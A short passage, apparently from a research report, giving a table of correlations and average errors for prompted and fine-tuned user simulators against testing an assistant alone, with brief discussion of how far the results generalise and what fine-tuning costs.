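|---|---|---|
| Correlation, prompted simulator | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Correlation, assistant answering alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Correlation, fine-tuned simulator | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Average error, prompted simulator | 19 points | 23 points |
| Average error, fine-tuned simulator | 15 points | 17 points |

The prompted simulator was worse than testing the assistant alone at predicting which questions people would get right. Fine-tuning made it better than testing the assistant alone, although with Llama the advantage was small. The test questions were new, but the conversations came from the same study, with the same two assistants and similar participants. A developer who wants this improvement for another product would probably have to record people using it first, an expense that a prompted simulator was meant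 to avoid.
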